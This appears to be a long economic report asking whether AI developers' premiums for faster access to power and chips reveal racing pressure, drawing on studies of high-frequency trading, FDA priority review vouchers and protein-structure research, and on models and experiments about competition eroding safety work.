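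Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and Zuckerberg thinks there is a 10% chance that it comes early. To see building too slowly as the greater risk, he would have to believe that being unprepared would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion. If he thinks the chance is 50%, the figure falls to $200 billion. Some of that loss would come from rivals getting ahead, and some just from Meta reaching superintelligence later.

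Meta would probably lose less than $200 billion by overbuilding, since it could eventually use much of the capacity. Zuckerberg has said the worst case would be having to slow new construction for a while, according to Gizmodo. If that slowdown cost Meta $50 billion and the chance of early superintelligence were 10%, being unprepared would have to cost only $450 billion to justify his view.

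## Have prices for speed measured races in other industries?

Stock traders and drug companies also pay to be early, and their markets are easier to study than the AI industry. Economists have measured the race between traders in detail, but they used the profits from winning rather than the price of speed. Drug companies pay a known price to be a known number of months earlier, but that price is a poor measure of how hard they are racing each other.

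### How traders profit from being first

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose one of them offers to sell 1,000 shares in a British company at £10.00 each. A moment later, the price of contracts tied to the main US share index jumps in Chicago, and the British shares are now worth £10.02. Until the seller cancels its offer, anyone who accepts it makes £20. Several fast traders send orders to buy while the seller sends a request to cancel, and whoever's message reaches the exchange first gets the £20. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

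Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on exchanges handling messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if every trader sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, one message has to come first, so somebody makes a profit. They found that competition, which would normally shrink such a profit, had only raised the speed a trader needed to win it, without making the opportunities smaller or rarer.

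A trader that stops paying for speed also loses money, because faster rivals accept its outdated offers before it can cancel them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm pays for speed and investors get worse prices. To fix this, Budish, Cramton and Shim propose holding frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. Orders that arrived in the same tenth would compete on price, so being a microsecond (a millionth of a second) faster would rarely help.

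The exchanges have little reason to switch to auctions, because they make money from speed by charging traders for faster data and for the right to put computers next to the exchange's own. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) found in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that US exchanges earn several times more from these services than from trading fees, which average $0.0001 a share. In their model, one exchange that switched to auctions would win customers, but once others copied it, they would all lose their income from speed.

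### Counting the losers

Public trading records leave out failed orders, so they don't show whether traders raced or who lost. Economists using these records could therefore value only particular trading opportunities. One of these, profiting from price differences between contracts on the S&P 500 index and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem by using the complete record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the data, which covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants went after the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some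 succeeded while others failed. To value each race, they compared the winner's price with the market price shortly afterwards.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. But races accounted for about a fifth of all trading, so the total prize came to roughly £60 million a year in Britain. Six firms won 82% of the races.

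Aquilina and colleagues estimate that winning these races is worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, assuming that races elsewhere resemble those in London. The estimate depends heavily on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race.

| Time within which messages must arrive | Races a day in a FTSE 100 share | Share of trading that is in races | Worldwide prize in 2018 |
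|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | $2.3 billion |
| About 200 microseconds on average (main estimate) | 537 | 21% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | $8.4 billion |

So even with a record of every message, the highest estimate is nearly four times the lowest. The method also misses any race in which the slower trader saw that it was too late and sent nothing.

### What speed fees would have shown

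A separate estimate of the prize lets us check what an analyst would have inferred from the price of speed alone. The three main US exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from selling speed in 2015, according to Budish, Lee and Shim. If that income grew by 10% a year, which they consider conservative, it reached $0.9 billion to $1.05 billion in 2018. Aquilina and colleagues' main estimate of the prize on the same exchanges that year is $2.8 billion, about three times as much.

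The fees were only about a third of the prize, so an analyst who assumed the two were equal would have underestimated it. Traders also pay for microwave links, special hardware and skilled staff, and they keep some of the winnings as profit. However, some firms may buy fast data without taking part in these races, and their fees should not count. The fees could be anywhere from 18% of the highest estimate of the prize to 79% of the lowest, and an analyst who had only the fees could not tell which percentage to use.

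Stating a premium per unit of time can also mislead. Around 2010, traders commonly measured their leads in milliseconds, and by 2021 they used microseconds and even nanoseconds. Suppose a trader used to pay $10 million a year to be a millisecond faster and now pays the same amount to be a microsecond faster. The price per microsecond has risen a thousandfold, but the prize may not have grown. Likewise, if the leading AI developers became so evenly matched that a week's lead mattered as much as a three-month lead once did, the premium per month would rise about thirteenfold with no change in the prize.

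### Buying four months from the drug regulator

When a company wins US approval for a treatment for a rare childhood disease, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can award it a priority review voucher. The holder can have a different drug reviewed in about six months instead of the usual ten. It can also sell the voucher, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget* explains. A voucher only shortens the review. It doesn't change the drug's chance of approval, according to 이 (2026), in *우선심사 바우처*, and the user must also pay a separate fee.

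Vouchers for the same four months have sold for very different amounts. One sold for $67.5 million in 2014 and another for $350 million in 2015, the highest price on record. In June 2025, Abeona Therapeutics sold one for $155 million. Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced a $200 million sale in January 2026, when Congress had still not renewed the lapsed programme, according to BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M*. In February, Cyprium Therapeutics sold one for $205 million (RARE Daily's *Cyprium to Sell PRV for $205 Million* (2026)).

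Congress renewed the programme that month until at least 2029, according to BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026). Rocket Pharmaceuticals sold the next voucher for $180 million in April. Denali Therapeutics later sold one for $195 million (RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*), Egetis Therapeutics sold one for $190 million, and Ultragenyx sold one for $203 million in an October deal (secwatch.observer's *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash* (2026)).

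The 2026 prices work out at $45 million to $51 million for each month gained, compared with about $17 million in 2014 and about $88 million at the record. The voucher price recently rose from $155 million to $205 million in eight months, and drug companies probably didn't become a third more competitive in that time. Buyers may have worried that vouchers would become scarce while the programme's future was in doubt, but prices stayed near $200 million after the renewal, so that can't be the whole explanation.

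The FDA also runs the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher scheme, which offers a review in one to two months. Companies can't transfer these vouchers (Fierce Pharma, *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*), so they have no market price. The scheme has been on hold since November 2026 (Barrie, 2026, *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*).

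### Earlier sales or a lead over a rival?

Drug companies would also pay for speed if they had no rivals. Suppose a drug will earn a steady $30 million a month until its patent expires, and the expiry date doesn't depend on when the FDA approves the drug. Approval four months earlier then adds four months of sales, worth $120 million. If the company pays $200 million for the voucher, it must expect at least another $80 million from something else, such as winning over doctors before a competing drug arrives. But if the drug will earn $60 million a month, the extra sales are worth $240 million, and the purchase isn't evidence of a race.

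Both companies would pay about the same price, because every voucher does the same thing. This makes the price easy to read, but it doesn't show how the buyers differ. If an analyst knew who bought each voucher, they could check whether a competitor had a similar drug close to approval. But Jazz and Ultragenyx didn't name their buyers, and PRV Watch (2025), a website that tracks the vouchers, lists 13 sales with no public price. The site also records the disease areas in which companies have used their vouchers, so an analyst could estimate how many went to drugs in crowded fields.

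Purchases by close rivals can also cancel out. If two companies are level and each buys a voucher for $200 million, together they have spent $400 million and neither has gained a lead.

### The cost of hurrying without a rival

Hurrying makes most development work more expensive, whether or not anyone is racing. One reason is that a company in a hurry pays for work it would otherwise have found unnecessary. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who is said to have tested 1,600 materials before finding a suitable filament for his light bulb. Testing them all at once would have been faster than testing them one at a time, but he would have had to pay for every test instead of stopping at the first success.

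Scherer considers a project with ten possible solutions, each with a 20% chance of working. The table applies his formulas to this project, assuming that each test takes a month and costs $10 million. The chance that at least one solution works is 89% in every row.

| Solutions tested at once | Expected time | Expected cost | Extra cost per month gained, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
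| 1 | 4.5 months | $45 million | – |
| 2 | 2.5 months | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 | 1.3 months | $66 million | $15 million |
| 10 | 1 month | $100 million | $103 million |

Each month saved costs more than the one before, and the last step adds $34 million to save about ten days. In practice, testing everything at once would cost even more than the table shows, because the company could not learn from early failures.

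The table also shows why an average premium can understate what speed is worth to a company. Moving from the top row to the bottom costs an average of $16 million per month gained. But a company that tests all ten solutions at once, when it could have tested five, pays for the last ten days gained at a rate of $103 million a month. If it values every month equally, a month must be worth at least that much to it, more than six times the average. An AI developer's most expensive purchase of speed is therefore better evidence of how much it values speed than its average premium.

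Hurrying raises costs more for some projects than for others. Economists measure this by the elasticity of cost with respect to time, where an elasticity of 2 means that finishing 1% sooner costs about 2% more. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) collected data on 29 new products and studied what determines this elasticity. Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) estimated it for 20 projects that set up factories abroad using US technology, and found higher elasticities for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. AI data centres are large and often use new equipment, so building one quickly is probably expensive even for a developer with no rivals.

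### What AI lacks

A race is easiest to measure when buyers pay for a standard product, the losers are visible and the value of winning is known. The AI industry doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

| | Stock trading | Review vouchers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the product standard? | Yes, at any one exchange | Yes | Nearly, for some rented chips, but not for most power and data centre deals |
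| Is the time gained known? | Yes, to the microsecond | Yes, about four months | Usually only as an estimate |
| Are the losers visible? | Yes, in message records | No | Rarely |
| Is the value of winning known? | Yes, within seconds | Partly, once the drug is on sale | No, and perhaps not for years |

Even very precise timing can't establish that there was a race without data on the losers. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined trading in Nasdaq futures on the Chicago exchange CME, where separate transactions often take place within microseconds of each other. Traders could have been racing to respond to the same news, one could have been responding to another, or the exchange could have been releasing orders in batches. The public data don't include failed attempts, so it's impossible to tell from them which explanation is right. The same kind of ambiguity arises when two AI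 developers buy generators in the same month.

Turbine makers and cloud companies have some of the data missing for AI in their private records, including which offers they turned down and what delivery dates customers asked for. A government with powers like those of Britain's financial regulator could demand these records. Analyzing them would still be slow. Aquilina and colleagues took about three years to get from the data to a first draft, mostly because nobody had used such data for research before.

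Private records would not show what leading in AI will be worth, however, because even the developers don't know. A trader's gain is visible in the market price a second later. Researchers in London could also average over hundreds of races a day in each share, so the fifth that lost money hardly affected the result. AI developers make far fewer large purchases of speed, so one bad purchase could distort any estimate based on them.

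## Does pressure to be fast reduce investment in safety?

Suppose a developer values finishing its next model a month sooner at $30 million. It will spend an extra month on safety tests only if it expects them to be worth at least that much, for example because they lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.3 percentage points. Economists have built many models of this trade-off, and two economists have measured a version of it in biology. There is less evidence about AI developers, and it is harder to interpret.

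### Winning by cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When m is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

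A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to lose everything to the winner also has an e of 1, even if it doesn't hate its rival.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/m, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely by x if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

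s = m/(e × n).

When there are five teams, m is 2 and e is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The table compares this case with others where m is also 2, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
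| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, partly because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the danger from its own shortcuts. But more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If the importance of capability (m) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

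The surprising result is that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team without this information has to choose a safety level that suits the average race, and most races between two teams are not close. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees its rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Other models reach different conclusions about how information about rivals affects risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite earlier work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Fudenberg and Koh also found that seeing a rival's progress sooner can make restraint possible. The firms in their model can slow down or speed up in response to what they see, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose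 a safety level once.

In this model, buying speed could also make the leading developer safer if it extends that developer's lead. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so its safety level is 0.3. If it buys early electricity that extends the lead to 0.5, it can raise its safety to 0.5. If the second team buys the electricity instead and narrows the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1. If both buy it, the lead and the leader's safety stay at 0.3, but both teams have paid for the electricity.

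### More firms, more resources and dearer computing

In the model above, safety lowers a team's score but requires no money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead gave each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

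They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, as in the suicide region of Tan's game of shared disaster. When there are fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from achieving AGI.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both speed and safety. In a crowded race, extra computing makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers in a two-firm industry could therefore pay the same premium for early capacity as those in a ten-firm industry, with the opposite effect on safety.

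The number of firms has different effects in other models. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adding a second competitor greatly increases the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but can also lead them to delay in the hope of learning from a rival's experiments. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to danger, as it is to how early they invest.

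Jensen and colleagues studied what happens when computing gets more expensive. Two developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, while more safety research lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts both. A developer's odds of not causing a disaster are proportional to

(safety computing)^a × (performance computing)^(−tb).

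Here a and b measure how well safety and performance improve with more computing, and t measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

More expensive computing makes two identical developers safer only if t is greater than a/b. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, each developer starts with an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, and a price rise makes each of them halve both kinds of computing. If t is 0.5, that chance falls to 77%, because the lost safety research matters more than the reduction in power. If t is 1.5, it rises to 83%, because the systems become less powerful and easier to control.

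A shortage that raises the price of chips and power could thus help or harm safety, even if developers want to win just as much as before. Nobody has a good estimate of t for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how safety improves with computing much less than how performance does.

In the model, a subsidy that gives one developer extremely cheap computing can make a disaster almost impossible, because its rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that performance is valuable only for winning, but even a real monopolist would want to start earning sooner.

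Smaller subsidies can backfire. Cheap computing for a slightly more cautious developer may just make the race closer or push its rival to cut corners. If one developer is cautious because it expects a disaster to cost it more, subsidising its rival is often safer. With a bigger lead, the reckless developer feels less pressure to cut corners, and the cautious one cuts safety less to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so the patterns are not mathematically proven.

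### A race game with real players

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company that develops a new technology. In every round, both players earned points and chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5.

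| A player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

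Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and neither held up. People with a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe as often as people with a 60% maximum, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, appear to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the statistics and discussion support this one.)

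The rules may explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. If two players both choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie with 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback would be only 10%, leaving an expected score of about 99.

In a post hoc analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so more than doubled. This suggests that one reckless competitor can make others reckless, although the data show only an association.

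The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again.

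Players who were behind also faced less risk, because only winners could suffer a setback. Someone certain to lose would earn 1.4 more points per round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. But in the AI race, a catastrophe could harm developers that are behind too. The experiment also can't show whether competition itself made people less careful, because it had no comparison group of people playing alone.

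Researchers might be able to run such experiments more cheaply with language models in place of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven models and human players played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
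| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also chose Unsafe far more often than people did. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Play also varied widely from person to person, while most of the models kept to a few patterns.

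Models may also misunderstand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling a model to play as a bolder or more cautious executive changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These simulated races are therefore better evidence about the models and their instructions than about how companies behave.

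### Rushed work in structural biology

Scientists who race to publish first also have to decide how long to keep improving their work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The field is unusual because a public database, the Protein Data Bank, gives each structure objective quality scores, such as resolution, which measures how much detail the experiment captured.

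Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project looked at the outset by predicting its citations from facts the scientists would have known, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely than those at the 10th to end up in a race between teams. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

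Hill and Stein also checked whether the gap in quality arises because promising proteins are harder to work out. Large proteins usually are harder, but adjusting for size shrank the gap by only about 10%. The same lead scientists also did worse work on their more promising projects than on their others, so the gap isn't simply due to careless scientists choosing promising proteins.

Hill and Stein's best test uses structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists do so for more than four-fifths, so the groups care less about being first. If promising proteins are harder to work on, they should be harder for both kinds of scientist. The table, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how projects near the top of the ranking differed from those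 near the bottom.

| | Structural-genomics groups | Other scientists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 |

Structural-genomics groups, which cared less about being first, spent more time on promising proteins, while other groups spent less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition. They think it probably understates the effect of competition, because the structural-genomics groups may have raced a little too.

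Human proteins provide another check because their medical uses attract more competition. Scientists finished them about two months sooner than other proteins, and at lower quality even though they are, if anything, slightly simpler. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields, varying how competitive a project seemed. Scientists expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they thought the competition was strong.

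Papers on the most promising structures had about 7.5 authors on average, compared with 6.5 for the least promising. Labs put more people on the promising ones but did worse work because they took less time. An AI company could likewise hire more safety researchers while racing and still test its models less thoroughly.

Later teams redid much of the poor work, and Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. AI developers can often repair a flawed model after release too, but they might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

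### Testing, staff and computing at AI companies

A similar study of AI would need a group that builds equally advanced models without caring who is first, but no such group exists. Most of the public evidence is news reports and statements by former employees, much of it about OpenAI.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got that much, according to people familiar with its work. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

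In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that about half of the company's roughly 30 people working on long-term AGI safety had left. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to check some new OpenAI models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

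These reports are consistent with a company cutting safety work to keep up, but each has another possible explanation. Automated tests can do in days what people did in months, though a faster test isn't necessarily as thorough. Employees may leave over a disagreement or for a better job. A safety team's share of computing can fall even while the amount it gets rises, because the total has grown so fast.

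The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for extra testing. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work over time.

Anthropic is a recent example of a developer choosing to go slower. In We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2, on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

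The delay shows that a leading developer can give up some speed for safety while its rivals keep going. But it may have given up much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, which supplied the takeoff scenario in Gan's model, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's researchers can still make progress because smaller-scale research continues while the large training run waits.

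In Gan's main case, arriving a month earlier is worth $27.5 billion to a developer with $1 trillion at stake, leaving aside the danger. Arriving six weeks later would cost about $38 billion, and two and a half days later about $2 billion. If the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, the company could still have a strong wish to win. The pause on releases could cost it more, because it postpones revenue from new models.

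### An accord with no speed limit

Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House accord two months before it announced the delay. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The plan also involves oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

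*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." He also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump also used the occasion to support building data centres quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, requiring developers to do more safety research without limiting their speed makes them race faster, which cancels some of the benefit.

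Audits could still ease the pressure if they convinced each company that its rivals were not cutting corners. In the race game, people were more likely to play Safe after their rival had done so. But audits could raise the risk if they also revealed how advanced each company's systems are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two hostile teams face a 42% chance of disaster if they know exactly how advanced each other's systems are, compared with 33% if each knows only about its own. An auditor could avoid this by reporting whether a company had completed its safety tests, but not how capable its models are.

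Companies might also welcome stricter rules than these. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. But a voluntary promise may not be convincing, because a company can abandon it when a rival pulls ahead.

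### Do speed and safety compete for the same resources?

Money is the easiest resource to share between speed and safety. Anthropic's $3.4 billion purchase of generators cost as much as paying 340 researchers $1 million a year for a decade, but a company that can raise billions could do both. Skilled people are harder to find. When a researcher moves from safety to capabilities, the safety team loses years of experience, and the company may not be able to hire a replacement quickly.

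Speed and safety compete more directly for computing power, because a chip can run only one experiment at a time. Adding chips can ease the conflict for a while. If a developer with 100,000 chips gives 5% of them to safety and then pays to get electricity sooner for another 50,000, its safety team gets 7,500 chips instead of 5,000 at the same share.

Whether the company's systems also become safer depends on how much harder they are to control. With the values of a and b used earlier and a t of 1.5, a developer that uses 50% more computing for performance needs 84% more for safety to keep the danger constant. The safety team would need about 9,200 chips, so its budget could rise by half while the company's systems became more dangerous.

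Time is the hardest resource to share between speed and safety. Developers can automate tests and run many at once, but they cannot fully test a model before training it, and some problems appear only after weeks of use. If a developer gets electricity four months early, it could spend one of those months on testing and still release its model three months earlier than planned.

Having the extra months doesn't by itself give the developer a reason to spend them on safety testing. If each month is still worth $30 million to the developer, another month of testing still costs it $30 million, even if it paid a supplier only $10 million for each month gained. Testing becomes cheaper only if further speed becomes less valuable, for example because the developer is now so far ahead that a rival is unlikely to catch up. If its rival also gets power four months early, neither has a longer lead or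 any more reason to spend the time on safety.

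## Could spending on speed serve as a running gauge of racing pressure?

If competition pushes developers to cut safety work, regulators would like to see the pressure building before the cuts happen. Tracking speed premiums every quarter might let them do that, but nobody publishes such a gauge.

The nearest existing measures cover parts of the problem, but none uses the price of speed. AI Datacenter Platform's *Market Indices* scores each region from 0 to 100 on how long a new data centre must wait for power. Northern Virginia scored 75 in late 2024, for a wait of 48 to 60 months, but the score doesn't include what anyone pays to avoid the wait. Globaia, a public dashboard, tracks the race through capability scores. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes combining several indicators of how much power different groups hold over AI.

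### Building the gauge

An analyst would start with purchases that differ only in delivery date. Chip rentals come close. The analyst would have to leave out purchases like Alphabet's acquisition of Intersect Power, which combined an early delivery date with land, staff and future projects.

Futures trading could make chip premiums much easier to calculate. In August, the futures exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced plans to start trading two contracts on 5 October, one representing a month's rent for an Nvidia H100 chip and the other a month's rent for a B200. If a B200 contract for this month cost $9 an hour and one for the same month next year cost $7, renting the chip for a month now instead of a year from now would cost $1,460 more, or about $122 for each month gained. But that price would reflect demand from everyone who rents these chips, not just AI developers.

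For each purchase, the analyst calculates the premium paid per month gained and subtracts the no-rival benchmark. The analyst then adds up the results for each developer and divides by the developer's size, because otherwise the gauge would rise whenever a company grew. The table shows a hypothetical developer that brings forward two 100-megawatt sites each quarter, one by paying for early power and the other by paying for early chips.

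| | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Premium per month for early power | $60 million | $66 million |
| No-rival benchmark for that site | $50 million | $50 million |
| Premium per month for early chips | $80 million | $90 million |
| No-rival benchmark for that site | $60 million | $60 million |
| Rival component for both sites (at least) | $30 million | $46 million |
| Developer's monthly computing bill | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
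| Rival component as a share of the bill | 3.0% | 3.8% |

If spring is 100, the gauge stands at 128 in summer, so the race seems to be intensifying. But suppose customers had started paying more for AI and the analyst missed it, so that the true summer benchmarks were 15% higher, at $57.5 million and $69 million. The rival component would then be $29.5 million, or 2.5% of the bill, and the gauge would fall to 82. With the same purchases, the race would seem to be easing. A 9% error in the benchmarks would be enough to erase the rise.

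Errors of that size are very likely. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in one quarter of 2026, and the earlier estimates of its no-rival benchmark ranged from $27 million to $449 million a month per 100 megawatts. If the benchmarks were 15% too low in both quarters, the gauge would still move in the right direction, but it would show a rise of 28% when the true rise was 82%.

The analyst also needs to know which purchases belong together. If the developer bought early power and early chips for the same site, it would need both to gain one month, so the analyst should add the two premiums and subtract a single benchmark. If the developer buys nothing in the autumn, the analyst should leave that quarter blank, because a zero would suggest the developer was no longer in a hurry when it might already have bought enough.

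With real figures, we could currently learn almost nothing about racing pressure from the power half of the gauge. The electricity premiums estimated earlier are all below the benchmark of about $45 million a month from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That doesn't rule out a race, because buyers might have been willing to pay far more than they had to. The H200 rents from late November imply a premium of $84 million a month for a cluster of roughly that size, but this is within the range of what Anthropic might pay even if no rival could overtake it.

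### What the data disclose

Chip rents are the most timely data, but there are several competing measures. When CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced an H100 index in July, it observed that no single, transparent reference price was widely established. The advertised H100 price that EconoTimes reported in October came from just 36 listings. Ornn's index is the first to use only completed transactions, according to Markets Media's *ICE, Ornn to Offer GPU Compute Futures*. However, GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, points out that Ornn and its competitor Silicon Data both run chip marketplaces. Both therefore have a stake in the market they measure. The indices also don't name buyers, so an analyst can't tell from them which developer is in a hurry.

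Company filings name the buyer but seldom show how much it paid for earlier delivery. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, so its public record is very short. An amendment on 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, of which $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That 12-month period had begun about six weeks before the amendment.

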